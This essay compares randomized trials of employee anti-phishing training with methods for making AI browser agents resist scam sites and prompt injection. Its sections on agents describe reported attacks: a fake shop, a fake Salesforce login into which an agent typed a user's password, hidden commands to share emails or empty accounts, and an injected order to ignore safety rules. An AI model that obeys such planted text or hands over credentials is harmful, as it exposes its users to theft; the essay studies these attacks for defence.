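# What human anti-phishing training tells us about training AI agents to resist scams

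## Phishing training for employees and skepticism training for AI agents

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages or web pages to trick someone into giving up credentials or money, or into running harmful software. Mail filters have never stopped all of it, so for about two decades employers have also trained their staff to spot what gets through. More recently, companies have begun to hand web tasks to AI systems that shop, log in and pay for a user, and those systems run into the same fake shops and fake login pages. Their developers, like employers before them, now have to work out how much it helps to train the target of the scam.

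Employers have field data on whether anti-phishing training works, some of it from large randomized trials, and the results are discouraging. It is less clear whether developers of AI agents can learn anything from these results, because language models differ from busy employees and much of the writing that compares the two relies on analogy.

### One simulated campaign, from email to training page

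A simulated phishing campaign is a batch of harmless phishing emails that an employer sends to its staff to test or train them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes campaigns that UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, ran with nearly 20,000 employees on about one day a month for eight months of 2023.

The security team first chooses a lure, the pretext for the message, such as a locked account, a shared document, or a changed vacation policy. UC San Diego Health took its lures from the templates of Proofpoint, a company that sells simulated phishing campaigns as a service. The team then has to exempt the messages from its own defenses. Otherwise, the mail system quarantines them, or its scanner opens the links and those clicks are recorded as an employee's. Both problems occurred in some months of the study, and the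 researchers removed the affected data.

In one of the ten emails, a supposed IT security team said it had suspended the recipient's account over suspicious activity and gave a link for resetting it. Most recipients did not click, so they got no lesson, and nobody told them the message was a test. Those who clicked landed on a web page explaining that the email was a simulation and giving advice on spotting the next one. Some saw a copy of the email they had just fallen for, with its warning signs in red, while others were asked questions about an example message. A button at the end recorded that the employee had finished, but employees could close the page immediately.

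Embedded training shows employees teaching material the moment they click on a simulated phishing email. It is based on the idea from learning science that people learn well from a real decision followed by immediate feedback. To test whether it worked, UC San Diego Health randomly assigned a fifth of its staff to a control group, whose clicks led to an ordinary error page that didn't mention phishing.

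Awareness training is scheduled, usually as an annual online course with a quiz. At UC San Diego Health, the personnel system assigns the course within a few weeks of hiring and again a year after each completion. Everyone has to take it, and it covers security in general. Embedded training goes only to people who fail a simulated phishing test, and it covers the kind of message that just fooled them.

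Researchers usually report a failure rate, the share of recipients who take the unsafe action that a study counts. Ho and colleagues counted clicks on the link. Another study may count only people who go on to type a password, which will give a lower rate for the same email, so two failure rates are comparable only when the definitions match. The rate also depends on the lure: it was 1.8% for the account-suspension email and 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

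A change in the failure rate can be stated in percentage points or as an odds ratio, and having two measures causes confusion. A fall from 14% to 12% is a fall of two percentage points. An odds ratio divides the odds of failing in one group by the odds in another, so a value below 1 means the first group fails less. In the same example, the odds are 12 to 88 and 14 to 86, which gives a ratio of about 0.84. Odds that are 16% lower sound like a much larger improvement than two fewer clicks per hundred employees, though both describe the same result.

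### Browser agents, and two ways to make them warier

A browser agent is a language model that opens pages, clicks, types and pays on a user's behalf. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on rebuilt copies of real scam websites, using a typical set-up. At each step, the model receives a screenshot, the page's address and a list of the text, buttons and fields on the page. It returns a single action, such as clicking, typing text or opening a new address. The browser carries out the action, and the process repeats until the model ends it with a message to the user or reaches a limit of 60 actions.

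A chatbot that gives an opinion on a suspicious email leaves the decision to a person, while a browser agent makes the decision itself. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) explains that when a model decides how to handle email, missing a phishing message is a completed security failure rather than bad advice that someone could still ignore.

Skepticism training changes an agent's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output, so that the agent is less likely to rely on claims on web pages without checking them. Developers can do this with examples or rewards. He, Han and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *SEA*, although their agents faced scammers in chat conversations instead of web pages. They gave a small open model a positive reward whenever it used a tool to verify a claim and a negative one whenever it transferred money or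 opened stored credentials. At the end of each conversation, the model also received a reward of plus 1 if the scam had failed or minus 0.5 if it had succeeded. On the Chinese-language tasks, the scammers' success rate fell from 84.3% to 38.8%.

The simpler method is to put written security advice in the text a model reads before or during a task, which leaves its weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, warning the agent that it might meet fraudulent sites and should check them before paying or giving out personal information. With this warning, the rate at which the three models they compared fell for scams dropped by 24 percentage points, and their task completion rate on honest sites dropped by three points.

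Developers sometimes use the word "training" for methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. *ClawdGo* (2026) offers "security awareness training" in which an agent plays attacker, defender and judge in turn, then updates a stored profile and memory. The weights stay the same, so this method belongs with written instructions. Products often combine written instructions with retraining. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its Atlas browser agent, then retrains the model against what they find and strengthens the safety instructions around it.

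These methods only loosely resemble the human ones. A penalty right after a bad action is like embedded training, and a warning sentence is like a reminder taped to a monitor. But an employee may stop noticing the reminder, while a developer can put the warning in every task, and a change to a model's weights applies to every copy at once.

### Deceptive pages and prompt injection

Wu and colleagues document a case from 2026 in which the top sponsored Google result for a television on wheels redirected to a shop imitating the supermarket chain ALDI. The shop had an unrelated web address, counters suggesting that stock was running out, and trust seals that no organization had issued. The real ALDI did not sell such a television. The shop's builder was targeting human customers, but an agent sent to buy the television would see the same pages.

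A fake login works the same way. In Security Boulevard's *Browser AI Agents* (2025), a syndicated post by the security company SquareX, researchers told an agent to log in to Salesforce, a business software service, and write a sales pitch. The agent searched for the site and opened the first result, a malicious advertisement. It typed the user's password into a copy of the login page, was redirected to the real one, and finished the job, so the user saw a completed task.

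In both cases the attacker wants the reader to believe falsely that they are dealing with ALDI or Salesforce. If that were true, the action would be exactly what the user had asked for. In prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker plants text in content that an agent reads, intending the agent to obey it as an instruction. Fortune (2025) gives the example of commands hidden in a web page, invisible to a person, that direct the agent to share the user's emails or empty a bank account. This can work without changing the agent's beliefs about the world, as long as the agent follows an instruction from someone with no right to give it.

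An agent can resist a planted command by following a rule about whose instructions count, and OpenAI writes in *Understanding prompt injections* that it trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. That rule doesn't help with the fake ALDI page, which gives no instructions. The agent has to find out whether the page's claims are true, as an employee must with an email about a suspended account. The fake page therefore resembles phishing more closely than a planted command does, and the studies of human training apply mainly to deceptive pages like it.

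OpenAI describes prompt injection as a kind of social engineering (manipulating the target's trust instead of breaking the software) and likens it to phishing. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls that comparison misleading. The objection seems right for simple attacks, since an employee would not wire money because invisible text told her to. But real attacks often combine commands with deception. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones look increasingly like social engineering. One of its examples is a friendly email about restructuring materials that falsely claims the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to retrieve employee records, which also serves as a command to retrieve them. *LoginTrap* (2026) describes a similar hybrid, a doctored page on which logging in appears to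 be a necessary step of the user's task, and classes it as "phishing-style" prompt injection.

The blurred labels matter because an agent that resists one kind of attack may not resist the other. He and colleagues found evidence of this when they ran their chat scams twice, the second time with added commands, such as an order to ignore safety rules. On the Chinese tasks, the scammers' success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the fall to Opus detecting the commands and becoming more cautious. They conclude that resistance to scams and resistance to injected commands are independent. That may be too strong, because they didn't test the commands without a scam. Still, a good score against prompt injection is weak evidence that an agent will resist fake shops.

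### The argument from human training

The pessimistic case about AI agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training people to resist deception has worked poorly.
2. AI agents face similar deception.
3. So training AI agents to resist deception will work poorly.

The first premise has good support, within limits. At UC San Diego Health, employees who received embedded training failed simulated phishing tests only 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than the control group. Ho and colleagues limit their conclusion to training as organizations commonly deliver it, and say that a very different method, such as live instruction tailored to each person's mistakes, might do much better. The premise is about particular courses and web pages given to busy people, and nobody has shown that resistance to deception can't be taught.

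*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) defends the second premise, arguing that web agents interact with pages much as people do and so inherit the "same cognitive blind spots". ScamWorld supports the narrower claim that frauds criminals built for people can also work on AI models, since all six models that Wu and colleagues tested fell for some of them. That does not show that agents and people are vulnerable in the same way. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of dark patterns (interface designs that steer users toward what the designer wants), raises the possibility that better reasoning and planning make an agent easier to manipulate, which is not a usual explanation for why employees click phishing links.

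Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on a third, usually unstated premise that whatever made the training fail in people also affects models. An employee may fall for a second phishing message because she closed the training page after the first, but a model can't skip its training this way.

DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, takes the opposite view in its newsletter, writing that programming agents to defend themselves "seems easier than the path to training the majority of humans". The comment appears in *Phishing for Agents*, which covers an experiment by Ang Li and colleagues at Columbia University. They planted Reddit posts that led shopping agents to a malicious site, where the agents followed the instructions they found. Every agent tested gave away credit card details in ten trials out of ten. The newsletter offers no evidence that agents are easier to protect,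 but one can infer some reasons they might be. A developer trains a model once and all its copies change, and the model processes every example in the training set. "Programming" also covers more than training, since a developer can deny an agent the power to make certain payments. OpenAI, which sells agents, likewise expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist social engineering better than a human agent. It adds that relying on this is not always feasible or cost-effective, and recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do.

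SquareX makes a third claim, that browser agents are more prone to phishing than employees, partly because they lack the regular security training that employees get. SquareX sells browser software that blocks such attacks, and its post ends with a description of the product. Its evidence is two demonstrations with one open-source agent and no human comparison group. The post rates agents below the average employee in security awareness, but TechRadar's *Thousands of organizations have a new, unexpected 'employee' onboard* quotes the company as rating them, "optimistically", level with one. If the trials are right that training changes employees' behavior very little, the lack of it can't explain much of any gap between employees and agents. SquareX also doubts that developers' training of agents will be enough, because good public datasets are scarce and attacks change quickly, reasons unrelated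 to how employees learn.

Knowing why anti-phishing training does so little for employees would settle what it can tell us about training AI agents, and researchers have proposed several reasons. Employees may not absorb the material, or may forget it within months. They may recognize a scam in principle but miss it while busy with something else. Repeated warnings and tests may make them less attentive. Real attacks may be such a small share of the messages a person receives (a low base rate) that constant suspicion isn't worth the effort. And the next lure may be new, especially if it comes from an adaptive attacker, who studies a defense and changes the attack until it works.

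To apply any of these reasons to AI agents, we need to know whether its cause exists in a model and whether anyone has measured it there. Employees may forget their training over a summer, but a model's weights stay fixed until someone changes them. An adaptive attacker, however, can target a model as well as a person. Where the cause plausibly exists but nobody has measured it, the human result gives developers something to test for but no estimate of what they will find. Where the cause is absent, the human result is no reason for pessimism on that point, though a model may still fail for reasons that don't apply to employees.

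## What randomized trials in workplaces found

The best evidence on how little anti-phishing training helps comes from randomized trials, in which an organization randomly assigns employees to receive training or go without and then compares how often each group falls for simulated phishing emails. Failure rates depend on many things besides training, such as the choice of lure, but random assignment means these affect both groups about equally.

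Five randomized workplace trials, with data from 2011 to 2025, had about 53,000 participants in total. Trained employees did slightly better than the comparison groups in the largest trial and slightly worse in the longest. The other three trials had too few employees in the key groups to support firm conclusions.

### A benefit of one or two points

The trial at UC San Diego Health is the largest. After removing inactive and temporary accounts, Ho and colleagues had data on 19,789 full-time employees, with roughly 3,950 in each of five groups. One was a control group, and the other four were assigned training pages that were either static or interactive and gave either generic advice or advice about the specific email the employee had clicked.

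UC San Diego Health also randomly split each group into four tracks, which received the lures in different orders. Every lure went to trained and untrained employees, so an unusually convincing one raised both failure rates.

Averaged over the ten lures, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points when calculated from unrounded rates. The gap was widest for an email about a building evacuation plan (11.7% against 8.6%). There was almost no gap for the vacation-policy email (31.0% against 30.8%), and trained employees did slightly worse on the account-suspension email. The kind of training hardly mattered, with average click rates between 11.9% and 12.2% for all four kinds. Neither interactive questions nor advice about the actual email produced a visible gain across the whole group.

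A gap of this size does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. If he sends a typical one of these emails to ten employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 77% at the untrained rate and 72% at the trained rate.

The averages cover everyone UC San Diego Health assigned to a training group, whether or not they saw a training page. In a typical campaign only about 10% of recipients clicked, so in the early months most employees in the "trained" groups had received no training. After eight months, 44% of all employees had still never clicked. The 1.7 points therefore measure what an employer gains by running the program, and the effect on a person who sees a training page could be larger.

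### Odds ratios and percentage points

Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect with a statistical model, which gave an odds ratio of 0.905. The 95% confidence interval was 0.863 to 0.950 (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well). They describe this as a 9.5% lower likelihood of failing. In a footnote, they treat the 9.5% and the 1.7 points as the same finding, but the arithmetic doesn't support that.

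The untrained failure rate was 13.76% before rounding, which is odds of 0.1596 (13.76 to 86.24). Multiplying by the model's odds ratio of 0.905 gives odds of 0.1444, or a failure rate of 12.6% (0.1444 divided by 1.1444). On this estimate, training lowers the failure rate by about 1.1 points, and the two ends of the confidence interval give reductions of 1.7 and 0.6 points. The raw failure rates, 13.76% without training and 12.04% with it, differ by about 1.7 points, roughly 1.5 times the model's estimate. They correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.86, just outside the confidence interval.

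The figures differ because the plain averages are unadjusted, while the model accounts for the lure, the month, the track and the number of times each employee had failed before. The model also includes a separate baseline tendency to click for each employee.

One likely source of the gap is the data that the researchers removed because of quarantined emails. These data came from one section of the control group in the third month and one in the fourth, so the control group's average for a given lure may cover a different mix of months and tracks from the trained groups' average. The model corrects for this difference, unlike the plain average.

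Adjusting for earlier failures could also shrink the estimate, and here the model may be the less reliable of the two. If training works, trained employees will have fewer earlier failures, so comparing people with equal numbers of earlier failures removes part of the benefit being measured.

Other differences between the calculations don't help explain why their results differ. The model leaves out the first month, when nobody had yet seen a training page, but including a month without a real difference between the groups would narrow the gap in the plain average, not widen it. The plain average also counts every lure equally, though one email went to 4,931 people and another to 23,526. Weighting the lures by number of recipients still gives 1.7 points.

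The organization's policies bar the researchers from releasing data on individual employees, so outsiders can't work out how much each adjustment contributes. Neither figure is clearly right, and the evidence supports about as much precision as "a benefit of one or two points." The larger figure has circulated more widely. *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025), a talk by two of the trial's researchers at the Black Hat security conference, gives only the 1.7-point figure on its slides.

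The trial was also limited to one healthcare organization, and it counted only clicks, so it can't show whether training stopped anyone from typing a password on the page that followed. The error page shown to the control group may have made some of those people more careful, which would make the training look slightly less effective than it is.

Employees weren't randomly assigned to the annual awareness course, which is mandatory. Ho and colleagues compared employees by how long ago they had completed it, and found no significant link between that time and failure (an odds ratio of 0.998 for each further 30 days, p = 0.06). This is weaker evidence than a control group would give, because the same pattern would appear whether the course did nothing or its benefit lasted the whole year. Ho and colleagues favor the first explanation because earlier studies found that what people learn in such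 courses fades within months.

### A trial in which trained employees did worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the longest of the trials, run at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees, at random times and mostly in random order.

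The company recorded clicks and "dangerous actions", which meant submitting a password on the fake site or enabling macros (small programs inside a document) in an attachment. In one half of the sample, employees who took a dangerous action landed on a training page that explained they had failed an exercise, pointed out the clues in the email, and offered a video and quizzes, both optional. Employees in the other half saw no training page, and nobody told them they had failed.

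The company was also testing warnings on suspicious emails and feedback to employees who reported them. It combined three warning settings, two training settings and two feedback settings into twelve groups of about 1,230 people each. The trained and untrained halves had the same mix of warnings and feedback, so those measures can't explain a difference between the halves.

Each half received about 58,900 emails. The trained half clicked 3,593 times (6.1% of emails), against 3,087 (5.2%) for the untrained half, and took 2,730 dangerous actions (4.6%), against 2,155 (3.7%). The trained half clicked 16% more often and took 27% more dangerous actions.

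The trained and untrained halves had similar numbers of employees who never took a dangerous action or did so only once. This is expected, since the two halves had the same experience up to a first failure. But more employees failed repeatedly in the trained half, where 801 clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

This result and the benefit at UC San Diego Health are both unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for each). Embedded training therefore seems to help slightly in some deployments and do slight harm in others. The two trials differed in several ways that might matter. One showed its training page after any click and the other only after a dangerous action, and the pages, employees and lures were also different. Lain and colleagues suspect that their page made some people feel protected, but they describe this as an open question, and their trial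 did not test it.

They also limit their conclusion to the method they tested, a voluntary training page shown after a failure. Three of the eight emails carried attachments, and the company couldn't detect when someone only opened one, so the click totals are too low. The company also didn't check the passwords that people typed, so the count of dangerous actions includes some employees who entered nonsense on purpose. Both problems should affect the two halves equally.

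Some of the same researchers later ran a smaller trial and found a hint of benefit. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, by Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), a Swiss company sent three emails to 4,554 employees in the late summer and autumn of 2021. The trial had nine groups because it also tested delayed training, rewards for reporting, and emails warning of consequences. To test embedded training by itself, the researchers compared 500 employees who got it with 510 who got nothing and never learned that they had failed.

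Among employees who had submitted a password at least once, the researchers found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees in repeat clicks, but a significant one in repeat password submissions (p < 0.05). Most of that difference came from people who fell for all three emails. They made up 0.7% of the trained employees (1 of 151) and 7.9% of the untrained ones (10 of 127).

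Overall, though, the trained group did slightly worse. Based on the published percentages, the 500 trained employees submitted passwords about 185 times in 1,500 emails (12.3%), and the 510 untrained employees at most 177 times in 1,530 (11.6%). By chance, more people in the trained group failed a first test, before they had received any training. The higher total doesn't cancel the finding about repeat failures, but it shows how few people that finding is based on. An email, copied to the employee's manager, that only warned of mandatory training after a second failure did at least as well as the training page.

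### Null results with few untrained employees

Unlike the trials above, which tested embedded training, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested scheduled courses at an American financial technology firm, using data from December 2024 to April 2025.

The firm randomly assigned its staff to three groups, balanced by department. One group of 6,023 watched videos about phishing and other deception and then took a quiz. Another 6,026 did the same and also worked through interactive exercises on sample phishing emails. A control group of 462 was trained only after the study. Within three months of the training, each employee received one simulated phishing email. The analysis covers the 12,511 people who completed the protocol, about 89% of those enrolled. Completion rates were similar in all three groups.

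Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked, compared with 9.8% of the control group. The click rate was 10.6% for the course with videos alone and 10.4% for the one that added exercises. If training had no effect, differences at least this large among the three groups would arise by chance about 45% of the time (p = 0.450). Rozema and Davis conclude that their results confirm the training was ineffective.

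The size of the control group makes that conclusion too strong. With 462 people and one email each, the 9.8% rests on about 45 clicks, and a handful more or fewer would change it noticeably. The standard error of the difference between the trained and untrained rates is:

√(0.105 × 0.895 / 12,049 + 0.098 × 0.902 / 462) ≈ 0.0141, or 1.4 points

Almost all of this comes from the second term, the control group's. The observed difference is 0.7 points in favor of no training, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from training being about 2 points better to about 3.5 points worse. Both estimates from UC San Diego Health, in which training was 1.1 and 1.7 points better, lie inside that interval.

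Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the courses at this firm had cut clicks by 1.7 points, a trial with these group sizes would have produced a significant result less than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance, it would have needed a true effect of about 4 points, enough to prevent two in every five clicks. Extra trained employees can't make up for a shortage of untrained ones, although Rozema and Davis say that the large trained groups give the study considerable power. If the firm had put a third of its staff in the control group, the interval would have extended only about 1.1 points on either side of the observed difference.

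The control group was small because the firm had to give most employees their annual training to meet its compliance obligations. Regulated employers will struggle to run this kind of trial, which may be one reason well-controlled evidence on scheduled courses is scarce.

Rozema and Davis also tested whether the effect of training depends on how difficult the email is. They report no significant interaction, but their p-value of 0.014 would pass the usual 0.05 cutoff. Trained employees clicked more than untrained employees on easy emails and perhaps less on hard ones. The change in click rate from training was 9 to 10 percentage points lower for hard emails than for easy ones. If the emails were spread evenly, only about 170 untrained employees received a hard one, so someone should repeat the test with a larger sample before relying on the result.

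Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, ran into the same difficulty more than a decade earlier. They worked with an organization of about 6,000 people in Washington, DC, and sampled employees at all levels of job experience. The final sample of 1,359 employees received emails in February, May and September of 2011. One group was a control, and the other four each saw a differently worded version of a training page. Each version stressed either the harm an employee had risked or the harm she could avoid, and described that harm as falling either on her or on her coworkers.

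In this trial, people in the control group who clicked on a phishing email saw a short notice that they had done so, without any advice. The comparison therefore measures what the teaching adds to the notice and would miss any benefit from the notice alone.

The first email, a fake notice about changes to the recipient's timecard, fooled 60% of the sample. An email sent three months later linked to a supposed newspaper article. Among people who clicked the first time, 217 of 640 trained employees (33.9%) clicked again, as did 63 of 173 in the control group (36.4%). Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect of either the training or its wording.

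The observed difference of 2.5 points in favor of training is larger than the one at UC San Diego Health, but the study had so few people that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10.6 points in favor of training to 5.5 points against it. The researchers report clicks on the third email by how often people had clicked before, not by training group, so the published figures don't show whether a second round of training helped.

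Caputo and colleagues list several possible explanations for the null result, including that embedded training doesn't work, that it needs repetition, and that the participants never read the training page. MITRE (2011), the research organization where Caputo worked, had already noted some of the study's limits in slides about its design. The study covered a single company with a somewhat highly educated staff, and there was no way to know whether anyone had read the training.

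### What the trials rule out together

Four of the trials allow a direct comparison of click rates. Most of the differences and intervals in the table were calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Trial | What untrained employees got | Untrained who clicked | Trained who clicked | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, ten emails | An error page | 13.8% | 12.0% | 1.7 fewer; by the model 1.1 fewer (0.6 to 1.7 fewer) |
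| Lain and colleagues, eight emails | Nothing | 5.2% | 6.1% | 0.9 more (p < 0.001) |
| Rozema and Davis, one email | Training after the study | 9.8% | 10.5% | 0.7 more (2.1 fewer to 3.5 more) |
| Caputo and colleagues, second email, earlier clickers only | A notice without advice | 36.4% | 33.9% | 2.5 fewer (10.6 fewer to 5.5 more) |

The click rates in different rows are not comparable because the emails and the employees differed, so the last column is more informative. None of these results is compatible with training that halves clicks. At UC San Diego Health, halving clicks would have meant a drop of almost 7 percentage points, but the most favorable figure is 1.7. The trial by Caputo and colleagues allows for the largest effect, but its interval ends at 10.6 points, and halving clicks would have meant a drop of 18.

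The kind of embedded training that employers usually buy is very unlikely to have a large benefit. The two trials large enough to measure a small effect found a difference of a percentage point or two in one direction or the other. An employer can't tell in advance whether the training will help or hurt, though a training page like those at UC San Diego Health seems more likely to help slightly than to hurt.

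There is less evidence against scheduled courses than against embedded training. It consists of one randomized trial with 462 untrained employees and one comparison without a control group. At the favorable end of the interval for the firm that Rozema and Davis studied, courses would prevent about one click in five, a modest effect that many employers would still pay for. Anyone arguing that AI agents will resist training because employees do should therefore rely on the embedded trials and treat the annual course as poorly tested.

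None of the trials had a control group that was new to security training. The organizations in the trials by Ho, Caputo and Lain and their colleagues already gave staff some training, and the control groups had mostly taken earlier courses. In the trials by Lain and colleagues, the company had also been sending simulated phishing emails before the study began. The trials therefore measured the effect of more training on people who had mostly had some already. A workforce with no training might do worse than any of these control groups, but employers have little reason to withhold a mandatory course to find out.

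Training could also have benefits that click rates don't measure. For example, an employee who reports a phishing email helps the security team remove it from other inboxes. Rozema and Davis found that 9.7% of trained employees reported the email, against 8.9% of the control group, a difference they call insignificant (p = 0.417). This estimate is also imprecise because the control group was small. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of 3.5 points, which would raise reporting by more than a third.

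Other kinds of training remain possible, including live instruction for individuals, which none of these trials tested. Dameff and Mirian said at Black Hat that researchers can find the "right" training, but asked how much time and money the search would take and how much of the gain a slightly different lure would erase.

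## Why other studies report larger effects

Randomized trials have found that anti-phishing training changes click rates by a percentage point or two, but many employers see far bigger improvements in their own figures. KnowBe4, which provides the annual course at UC San Diego Health, says that 30% or more of users often fail a simulated phishing test at organizations with no training, and that the rate often falls to around 5% after a year of training and frequent tests. Academic studies sometimes report large gains too. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) describes 20 European companies where the failure rate halved within six months.

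These counts may well be accurate, but they compare the same workforce at two dates, and its failure rate can fall between them for reasons other than training.

### Easier emails can look like learning

The choice of email affects click rates more than anything else researchers have measured. At UC San Diego Health, two emails about employee benefits had click rates of 7.6% for a notice about open enrollment and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. An employer who sent the vacation email in January and the enrollment email in June would see clicks fall by three quarters, even if nobody had learned anything.

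The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a way to rate emails so that employers can put their click rates in context. Slides by NIST show rates that run from 3.2% to 49.3%. The NIST Phish Scale, which NIST (2023) explains in a user guide, rates how hard it is for people to detect that an email is phishing. Raters count the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, odd formatting or a suspicious link. They also judge "premise alignment," or how well the story fits the recipient's work. The two ratings combine into a level of difficulty:

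| | Story fits the work poorly | Story fits moderately | Story fits well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few cues | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some cues | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many cues | Easy | Medium | Medium |

A misspelled fax notice sent to an office without a fax machine would be easy to detect, while a well-written calendar invitation to a performance review would be hard.

Rozema and Davis used the scale in their trial at a financial technology firm. Two members of the firm's IT security staff independently rated each of 19 email templates, and a third helped settle disagreements. Among employees randomly assigned an easy email, 7.0% clicked, compared with 8.7% for medium emails and 15.0% for hard ones.

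Rozema and Davis regard this as the first large validation of the scale, but their published scores don't match the difficulty labels. A fake spreadsheet attachment labeled easy and a fake Word attachment labeled hard both score 14 cues and a moderate fit. An email about software vulnerabilities is labeled hard, but it has the most cues of any email (18) and the lowest score for fit, which makes it easy on NIST's grid. The easy and hard emails both average about 15 cues. The trial is therefore good evidence that some emails fool twice as many people as others, but weak evidence that the scale can predict which ones.

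Suppose a company with 1,000 employees runs two campaigns a year apart and trains everyone in between, but the training does nothing, so employees always click at the rates that Rozema and Davis measured. In the first campaign, the company sends hard emails to 600 people, medium ones to 300 and easy ones to 100, and about 123 people click (90 + 26 + 7). A year later it sends 100 hard emails, 300 medium ones and 600 easy ones, and about 83 people click (15 + 26 + 42). The security team can report that the failure rate fell by a third, from 12.3% to 8.3%, but it fell only because the emails were easier.

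If the company had left half its staff untrained, that half's click rate would have fallen by the same four points, and the team would have seen that training made no difference. Without an untrained group, a company can also miss real learning if the later emails are harder. But companies have more reason to make later emails easier. Rozema and Davis point out that an organization with a target click rate, such as 2%, may reach it by sending emails much less convincing than those of real attackers.

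The difficulty of the test emails can also affect the results of a trial with a control group, if training helps against some emails and not others. Rozema and Davis predicted that interactive exercises would help most against easy emails, but trained employees did worse than untrained ones on easy emails and perhaps better on hard ones.

They call this interaction (p = 0.014) not statistically significant and, in the next sentence, "marginal". A stricter cutoff of 0.01, to allow for their five hypotheses, would justify that wording, but they don't mention one. With so few untrained employees, the pattern could still be due to chance. If it is real, a trial using only easy emails could show that training does harm, while a trial of the same course using only hard emails could show that it helps.

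### Studies without an untrained group

Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) call their study, *Evaluating organizational phishing awareness training on an enterprise scale*, a controlled experiment. They sent three simulated phishing emails to about 5,000 employees of an Israeli financial institution. Employees clicked more on emails with personalized phrasing, and the timing of training before an email made no significant difference. According to Ho and colleagues, failure rates fell over time, but the study had no true control group. Researchers can control the wording and timing of their emails without leaving a group untrained for comparison. Without that group, they can't tell whether failure rates fell because employees learned something or because the later emails were less convincing.

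Tóth and colleagues wanted to test mandatory training, because Lain and colleagues had tested only a voluntary training page. During 2024 they sent simulated phishing emails to more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded an attachment or submitted information had to complete a short module before resuming work. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the mandatory training began. It fell to a low of 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter.

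The researchers randomly divided employees into 30 groups, partly to make colleagues less likely to warn each other, but they don't describe an untrained group, so the fall could have several explanations. The 31 email templates had failure rates from 0% to 36%, and nobody received the same template twice, so each person's later emails differed from the one in January. The estimate of improvement therefore depends on how convincing the January emails were.

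Some of the later emails can be identified by their subjects. A Halloween raffle fooled 5.5% of recipients, a holiday gift 2.3% and a set of Black Friday deals 1.6%. If these went out in season, they made up about a third of the emails in the last quarter. So few people may have fallen for them because employees had become more careful by then, or because the emails weren't very tempting.

The staff and their habits also changed during the year. Most employees were on leave for part of July and August, when they read less email. In hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures, so the overall failure rate would change with hiring even if no individual's behavior did.

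Tóth and colleagues also conclude that employees who failed a test and completed the training were on average "70% less likely" to repeat the mistake. They base this on the finding that about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again. To support the claim, they would need to know how often similar people fail again without training.

Some arithmetic suggests that people may pass about as often without training. Across the whole year, 5.1% of emails led to an unsafe action. Someone who fails at that rate has a 77% chance of passing the next five emails after a first failure (0.949 to the fifth power) without having learned anything. People who have already failed once are probably more susceptible than average, so their chance would be somewhat lower, which is close to the 70% that the researchers attribute to training.

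Statistical models can only partly make up for a missing control group. Ho and colleagues describe one study that applied a regression model to eight months of records from an enterprise with 19,000 employees and concluded that embedded exercises help. They describe another, of 2,000 employees at a US university, in which people who had completed awareness training clicked more than those who hadn't. Neither study had a properly randomized control group, so the trained and untrained employees may have differed before the training.

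### When a click triggers the training

Embedded training also makes an employer's records harder to interpret, because only people who clicked see the training page. A security team that follows only those people will see a large improvement even if the training has no effect, since all of them failed the first test and most will pass the next one.

Comparing people who clicked with everyone else makes training look less effective than it is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of a large research university that sent 17 simulated phishing campaigns to 19,341 faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. Of those who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked.

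The gap of about 11 points may partly reflect lasting differences between people, because some employees' jobs or habits lead them to click more than others, even without training. If the click and the training page that followed it caused the entire gap, the program would be doing serious harm. Hydari and colleagues therefore tried to separate the lasting differences from the effect of a click on the same person's later behavior.

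Comparing each employee only with her own average removes lasting differences between employees, but it can also introduce a statistical artifact known as Nickell bias. On these records, the method suggests that clicking on one email lowers the chance of clicking on the next by 8.8 points, an apparent benefit of the training page that Hydari and colleagues reject as a result of this bias. Suppose an employee clicks on exactly two of ten emails, at random. After one of her clicks, the other nine emails include only one click, so the chance that it comes next is 1 in 9, or 11%. After an email she ignored, the other nine include two clicks, so the chance is 22%. She therefore appears 11 points less likely to click after a click, though she hasn't learned anything. The bias shrinks as the number of emails per person grows, but the university's employees received only about ten each.

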